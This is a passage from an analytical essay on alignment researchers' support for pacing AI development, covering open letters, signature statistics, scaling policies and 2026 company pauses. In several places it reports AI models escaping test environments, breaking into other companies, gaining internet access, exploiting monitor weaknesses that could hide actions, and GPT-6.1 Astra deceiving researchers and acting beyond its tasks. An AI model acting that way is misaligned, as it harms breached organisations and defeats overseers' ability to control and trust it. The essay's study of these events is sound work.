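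The respondents may not be typical even of early signatories, since three-quarters of the people contacted didn't take part. But a few cases like Vardi's are enough to show that a signature doesn't imply agreement with the text. Struckman and Kupiec also say their interviews leave out people who disagreed with the letter's call for caution, and people who shared its caution but not its solution. Few of the people they name worked mainly on alignment, so the interviews are better evidence about how people treat open letters than about what alignment researchers want.

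The number of signatures is uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the letter had over 50,000 signatures within two months, while the Future of Life Institute's own page shows 31,810. Anyone could fill in the online form, and false entries were a known problem, which may explain part of the gap.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and the headlines

The 2026 letter is only a few sentences long, and Mowshowitz quotes all of it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories write that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They say society "may need the option to buy time", but competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They ask for those tools.

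CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) gave the impression that the signatories wanted a slowdown to start now, but they didn't ask for that in their letter. In the first sentence, the reporter, Hadas Gold, wrote that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up.

Other outlets described the letter more accurately. Fortune (2026) correctly reported a request for tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". The Next Web's headline, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, is also accurate. Notebookcheck's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, is misleading because the signatories asked for a way to slow AI, but the article's first sentence is accurate. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international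 coordination to pace automated research* explicitly notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

"Slowdown" is also too broad a word for what the tools would do, because the signatories wrote about slowing an acceleration. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI advances by 1 unit this year and that automated research would raise this to 2 units next year and 4 the year after. If governments limited the advances to 1.5 units and then 2, the acceleration would be considerably slower, but AI would still end up advancing twice as fast as it does today. A signatory could be content with that. The request also covers only automated AI development, so it wouldn't necessarily affect a company whose human engineers train a larger model.

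Later policy recommendations from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, give a clearer picture of what the tools might look like. IFP suggests that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying that both sides follow them. IFP says this work would "create option value", and Carlsmith's phrase "building the brakes" describes the same thing. Carlsmith signed the letter and linked to his March essay in the comments field.

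CNN's version does have some basis, because some signatories want a slowdown soon. On launch day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signatures and the 70 public comments in *Pacing the Frontier*. David Clyde, who works on the initial training of OpenAI's models, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see without "a near-future negotiated slowdown". His colleague Leo Gao wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban might soon become urgent.

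Others signed the same text with very different views. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down shouldn't mean less research and development, and wanted companies to shift more of their effort to safety. An OpenAI employee who goes by viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause.

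Marta, the hypothetical researcher who wants the option of a halt but not a halt today, could sign this letter without hesitation. Her colleague, who thinks a halt would be a mistake, might sign it too, just in case he is wrong.

Some signatories signed to show how many people agreed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in the United States and China, and in each lab, saw that all the others also wanted to slow down. This fits the stag hunt, a game in which cooperation depends on mutual trust, but American employees can't supply China's side of that trust.

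The timing may also have mattered. A week before the letter was published, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). At least one signatory, an engineer at Meta, mentioned the breach in his comment. Support given so soon after an alarming event may fade, or people may have learned something lasting from it.

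### What the letter shows about alignment researchers

The signatories included Anca Dragan, who oversees AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind; Saachi Jain, the head of safety at OpenAI; Summer Yue, the director of alignment and risk at Meta; and Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic. Their signatures are good evidence that wanting the option to restrain AI is a respectable position among senior alignment researchers, including those at companies racing to build it.

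Several of them also described restraint as a way to help alignment research rather than a substitute for it. Zachary Kenton, who leads a team at Google that studies how people can supervise AI, wrote that the option to buy time "would be extremely useful" for alignment research. He thinks the supervision problem is solvable but that researchers need more time. Perez wrote that safety teams already have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks, and that at some point they will meet problems that take longer.

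The comments can't show how common this view is. Only about 6% of the launch-day signatories commented, and those with strong feelings were probably more likely to do so.

### How much support a signature count shows

Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by the researcher Andrew Trask of the share of each company's employees who had signed by the evening of the launch. For each company, Trask divided the number of signatures on the website by the number of employees on LinkedIn.

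| Employer | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The 96% of employees who didn't sign the letter may still support it, since nobody asked most of them. If 90% of a company's staff agree with a letter and one in nine of those people signs it, 10% of the staff will have signed. The same share will have signed at a company where only 10% agree and all of them sign. Assuming that everyone who signed meant it, support at Anthropic, where 9.8% signed, could be anywhere from 9.8% to 100%.

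The figures also cover entire companies. The signatories include recruiters, account executives and a content producer, and the LinkedIn totals include thousands of people in similar jobs. Google's total is especially doubtful because some of the signatories work in parts of Google outside DeepMind. Calculating the share of alignment researchers who signed would require knowing how many work at each company, and the surveys of alignment researchers also lacked a reliable headcount. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the best-known names signed.

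The number kept growing after launch day, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison later gave it as 1,324, an increase of 17%. A count taken in the first few hours depends partly on whom the organisers had already contacted, so small differences between companies don't mean much.

Anthropic's staff were five times as likely to sign as Google's, but the signature counts don't show why. Anthropic may attract people who are more worried about AI, or the organisers may have known more people there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders also signed, and the company publicly supported the letter, which made it safe to sign and perhaps slightly awkward not to.

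Employers can also discourage people from signing. On launch day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) kept their names off the public list. Some may value their privacy or dislike online arguments, but others may have worried about their managers or their next job. Anyone more worried than that wouldn't have signed at all. Two of the companies had endorsed the letter, so the pressure there was probably to sign. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the government to prepare for something that would bind every competitor equally. A letter asking a company to stop its own training runs would be a much harder test of its employees' willingness to sign.

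People who don't sign an open letter have nowhere to leave a comment, so their reasons are mostly unknown. They may disagree with the letter, agree with its aim but dislike the wording, have a rule against signing anything, or never have seen it. Most researchers at universities and non-profit organisations couldn't sign the 2026 letter, whatever they thought of it.

### Researchers who declined or objected

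Yudkowsky declined to sign the 2023 pause letter. He wrote in *Time* that March that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little, although he thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Someone who judged only by the signatures would count Vardi, who rejected almost every line of the letter, as a supporter of a pause, and would leave out Yudkowsky.

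Nate Soares of MIRI made a similar complaint about "Pacing the Frontier", which wasn't open for him to sign. He thought it decent by the standards of 2024 but still "softpedaling", and went through it clause by clause. The text opens with the hope that AI could help create a dramatically better future, though "that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares objected that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a more than 90% chance of destroying civilisation. He wrote that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed like that about it.

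He approved of the sentence about AI advancing beyond human control and of the admission that society might need to buy time. He mainly criticized the listed purposes for that time as ambiguous. "Address emerging risks" could mean dealing with present-day models that break out of their test environments, or with future machines that replace humanity. He also thought that "security measures" would be useless once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves, and that mentioning them makes the problem sound manageable by ordinary methods.

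Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but defends the ambiguity. He thinks the drafters were about as explicit as they could be without losing important signatories. They kept those signatories partly by leaving out the full scale of the danger and avoiding words such as "pause". He may well be right about the tactics. But if the drafters chose the wording to suit as many people as possible, the number of signatures partly measures how well they chose it.

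Other researchers object to calls for a pause. Alex Turner, whom McLean interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, saw the proposals as a panicked response, and Belrose argued that a pause would make alignment research worse. Both objections are compatible with concern about safety. The alignment researchers who don't sign a letter therefore include some who think it goes too far and some who think it doesn't go nearly far enough.

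### Amodei's essay and the replies

In June 2026, Amodei compared AI's encounter with politics to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which two hobbits try to hurry a walking tree that needs a day to say hello. The comparison appeared in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In July he signed "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories said only that society may need the option of pacing the frontier. His own essay, published on 12 September, had a stronger title, "We Must Pace the Frontier".

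The news agency ANI reported that month that Amodei had proposed three steps: AI companies would accept embedded evaluators, who are outside experts examining a company's work from within; the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress; and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two depend on rival companies and foreign governments.

An embedded evaluator might discover that a model is dangerous, and might one day help verify an agreement between companies. But a company that lets evaluators in hasn't promised to delay training its next model. Anthropic's commitment didn't start a slowdown, though it would make one easier to verify.

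Altman had already told a podcast in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt to new capabilities, Axios reported. In September he agreed that frontier AI development needs pacing and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Outsiders can hold OpenAI to that pledge, but it is much harder to hold Altman to his agreement about pacing because he gave no speed or date.

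Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, posted "Dario is right" without committing xAI to anything. He had signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced xAI about four months later. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was the one major company conspicuously missing from the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier".

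## What laboratories promised and did

The leading AI companies have promised to add safeguards or stop if a model reaches a stated capability, which is more specific than Altman's agreement about pacing. In 2026 one of OpenAI's models reached such a capability, and security failures led both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their training.

### How a conditional commitment works

Karnofsky, who had proposed tool AI in 2012, described these promises in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He called them "if-then commitments", an idea he had helped develop in 2023. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

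1. The developer chooses a threshold, or tripwire. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
2. The developer tests each new model to see how close it is to the tripwire.
3. If a model has the ability, two safeguards must be in place. Even a determined user must reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can undo its training to refuse.
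4. If the developer can't provide these safeguards, it doesn't release the model or even store it. In practice this probably means pausing development when the tests give early warning.

Researchers can't safely run the ideal test, which would give amateurs laboratory equipment and the model and see whether they built a weapon more often than a similar group without the model. They can substitute a harmless task of similar difficulty, but such trials are slow and expensive, so most developers use question-and-answer tests that are easier than building a weapon. A model that fails these tests is probably not dangerous, but passing them doesn't show that it is.

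Karnofsky therefore recommends leaving a margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scoring 80 on such a test might be dangerous, each new model scores 10 points more than the last, and the safeguards take as long to build as a new model. A company that starts on the safeguards when a model scores 70 will have them ready when the next model scores 80. If it waits for a score of 80 to start, it has to hold that model back for as long as it takes to build another.

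The commitment limits capability only until the safeguards exist. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can therefore both accept it, since someone who never expects one thinks the promise will require little more than running the tests. In Carlsmith's terms, it is a rule for keeping a developer's frontier inside its safety range.

### "Pauses done right"

Companies often call a set of these commitments a responsible scaling policy, or RSP. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that people who wanted a pause should campaign for good RSPs instead. He disclosed that he had helped draft Anthropic's policy.

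He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should state that condition and get it written into the policies. He also thought companies would accept limits on future models more readily than they would give up income they already had. Once several companies had adopted such policies, he thought, governments could make them compulsory for the rest.

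Hubinger's version could lead to a very long pause. He thought researchers could already test reliably whether a model could do something harmful if it tried, but not whether it would try. Testing for ability is enough while models are too weak to take over from humans. Once they are strong enough, a developer would have to understand a model's internal workings well enough to rule out hidden deception. If nobody could do this, companies would have to stop scaling and move people and money into interpretability research.

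In the replies, one commenter complained that the existing policies were vague about which tests a company would run and how it would respond to the results, and that the plan for the most dangerous models amounted to working something out later. The commenter also pointed out that Anthropic had reserved the right to break its commitments if it feared losing the race to a less careful competitor. They thought this exception was reasonable but worried that policymakers wouldn't notice it. A second commenter expected companies to "re-interpret the goalposts" when a pause became expensive, and wanted them to say openly that a pause might last for years.

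Hubinger and the commenters were partly talking about different things. He was describing a strict policy that governments would eventually enforce, while they were worried about what a company would do with a policy it could edit.

### Anthropic changes its policy

By 2024 Anthropic had committed to pause development and release whenever its safeguards fell behind. It replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, the company would pause for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety goals and regular reports on risk.

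Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument has some merit. If Anthropic were one month ahead of the next company and paused for six months, the pause would delay the world's most capable model by at most one month. For the other five months, Anthropic would lose customers and influence without delaying the frontier further. But the pause would still keep Anthropic from building a dangerous model itself, which matters if each company that has one adds to the risk.

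The newsletter Transformer titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The new condition removes the promise when the race is close, which is when a company has most reason to skip safeguards. It also makes cooperation harder, because a company that will stop only when it is well ahead can't assure its closest rivals that it will hold back if they do.

Before Anthropic made its restraint depend on other companies, Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its own adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's 2023 policy also had an exception, but the commenter who defended it had in mind a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe, which is a much less ordinary situation than a close race.

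This is good evidence for the objection that companies can rewrite their commitments. It is weaker evidence against the rest of Hubinger's plan, because he wanted governments to make the policies mandatory, and Anthropic's was still voluntary.

### The restraint of 2026

Transformer's title proved premature, because within about six months both OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily paused some of their work. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks.

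| Company and date | What it limited | How long | Trigger | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that its Astra model might be critically dangerous | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI, same announcement | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same | To test safeguards and alignment on smaller runs first |
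| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Higher-risk training environments, and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the environments | Followed break-ins by its own models during tests | To improve alignment and security |
| OpenAI, 1 September | Access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities | No end date given | Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold | To prevent misuse |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access | To strengthen containment |
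| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released; a successor came out 50 days later | The model overstepped its instructions in internal tests | It fell short of OpenAI's standard |

OpenAI paused only part of its work in August. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the largest run ten days after that announcement, according to its *Path to Astra*.

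OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its newly secured systems before other research, which partly answers Belrose's objection that a pause would delay alignment research.

The company also began to monitor much more of its training. Automatic detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm; otherwise, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a task takes about 20% as much computing power as the task itself. This extra computing is an alignment tax of sorts, but it does not make the model less capable.

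### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets levels of dangerous capability, the highest of which is "Critical". In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promised to pause the training of a model that reached that level. GPT-6 Astra tested this promise. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

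OpenAI had already paused many Astra experiments in August, when it only suspected that the model was Critical, but it let others continue because they met its new security rules. Two days after confirming that Astra was Critical, it began releasing the model to selected customers. The version for general use refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI therefore treated the threshold as requiring better safeguards, and whether it kept its promise depends on whether those safeguards were good enough, a judgement OpenAI made itself.

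OpenAI was also changing its rules at the time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was revising a framework that mostly dated from 2023 because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Hubinger's critics had worried about this situation. But a company can also rewrite its rules to make them stricter, and the measures OpenAI announced in August added controls on training and internal use. A better test than the revision itself will be whether the finished framework still commits OpenAI to stop at any point.

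Restricting access to Astra protects against customers who would misuse it, but much less against the model itself, which could still use its hacking ability inside OpenAI's own systems. This is one reason OpenAI also needed to monitor its internal use of the model.

### How the September pause ended

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped from isolated environments and reached the live internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

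This was an example of capable models helping with safety by improving containment. But testing a model's containment doesn't show whether the model would try to escape, or make it less likely to try.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, with internet access blocked, and announced this three weeks later, on 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The 2023 letter had asked for a verifiable pause, and this one fell short because rivals couldn't tell when it had ended.

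Outside checks were also incomplete. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

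OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days, about a seventh of the six months requested in the 2023 letter. This total overstates the time lost, because the August pause covered only part of the company's training.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), a summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

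Gangwar called this a cancellation and Beaumont called it a delay. Both descriptions are defensible, because OpenAI never released version 6.1 but did release GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI presented the new version as its most capable model for complex professional work. The company had held back one model because of its behaviour, but it didn't limit how capable the next one could be.

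This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company holding back a model because of misalignment, since the problem was what the model tended to do with its abilities. It is also an ordinary commercial decision, because a business that buys an agent to prepare its accounts doesn't want one that opens other applications without permission, even if nobody is worried about losing control of AI.

### What had resumed by late November

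OpenAI had restarted all the training listed in the table by 1 October, and in November it was releasing new Astra models again. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt to releases. On 23 November OpenAI began offering a version of another model, GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday conversation in ChatGPT.

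Some restrictions came later than the ones in the table. Anthropic said in November that it had delayed part of a recent model's pretraining, the first stage of training, to strengthen security. It had also temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay future releases. These restrictions are a real disadvantage in a competitive industry, but each company can decide for itself when to lift them.

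### What the companies' plans put effort into

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, details Google DeepMind's technical strategy, which concentrates on misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, the company would look for dangerous abilities, protect the model from theft, restrict access and monitor use. To address misalignment, it would train models to behave well, with AI systems helping people judge their answers, and would monitor and contain the models in case that training failed.

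Shah and colleagues assume that AI won't stop improving when it reaches human level, so they plan for more capable systems. Their approach includes restrictions, such as suppressing particular dangerous abilities, but these are meant to make powerful systems safer. In Carlsmith's terms, nearly all of this work widens the safety range.

In their 2025 frameworks, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all tracked whether a model could help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research, though Anthropic was still deciding how to handle cyberattacks. The frameworks differed more on what would happen if the safeguards weren't ready.

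| Company and version | Promise if a dangerous model's safeguards aren't ready | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Delay release until they are ready, and limit further training if necessary | Replaced in February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Release or development might go on hold | Not covered here |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Withhold a "High" model from release, and pause training at "Critical" | Under revision from August 2026 |

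None of these plans sets a permanent limit on capability. A threshold in them is a point at which the company must have certain safeguards before proceeding, and the company expects to be able to develop them. Sometimes it hadn't yet defined them. Anthropic's 2025 policy named abilities that would require a fourth level of safeguards but didn't specify those safeguards, so a model with those abilities would have had to wait until the company did. In principle that could have meant a long halt, but the company could also have written easier requirements.

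The plans are better evidence of what companies intend to do than of how much they spend on it. OpenAI described goals such as making a model resist attempts to trick it, which nobody yet knows how to do fully. Anthropic gave one of the few concrete figures: it expected 5–10% of its employees to work on security and related tasks. That figure doesn't show how many people were trying to align models, or how that number compared with the number making them more capable.

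A proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comes closer to a ceiling. In an essay of 22 November 2026, he called for industry-wide limits that laboratories could exceed only when they understood well enough how their models behaved. Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", in a post quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). The proposal resembles the final condition in Hubinger's 2023 plan, but applies to all companies instead of one. The limits would end once researchers understood the models well enough, however, and Exame noted that the proposal doesn't commit any company to stop.

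### Companies and their researchers

Executives decide whether a company pauses training, and alignment researchers may have little influence on the decision. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, because Beaumont reported that it followed concerns from OpenAI's own researchers. But those concerns were about one model, and someone can want to delay a badly behaved model without wanting AI capabilities in general to grow more slowly.

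Companies have other reasons for restraint. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue or complain to a regulator. It was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and another break-in would probably worry its investors. Even a company with no interest in alignment would have had good reasons to secure its training systems after July. Competition discourages restraint, so a company that keeps training may still have many researchers who would prefer it to stop.

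Some employees of both companies want more restraint than their employers have shown. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Some employees thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. Another option was to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories. Anthropic objected that an internal model isn't automatically safe, a fair point after a year in which several models escaped during tests.

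Two dozen sources among thousands of employees are enough to show that this disagreement exists, but not how common each view is. People who talk to reporters about danger are also probably more worried than their colleagues.

A job in alignment at one of these companies also doesn't show that a researcher approves of its pace. Marta, the invented researcher, works at an AI company because it has the models she needs to study. Others may want the salary, hope to influence decisions from inside, or think the present speed is fine. Hubinger, a real researcher, helped write Anthropic's first scaling policy and still worked on alignment there in September 2026, when he wrote, in a post that Freedom Bunker reproduced, "If we are to survive, we must pace the frontier." He added that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.
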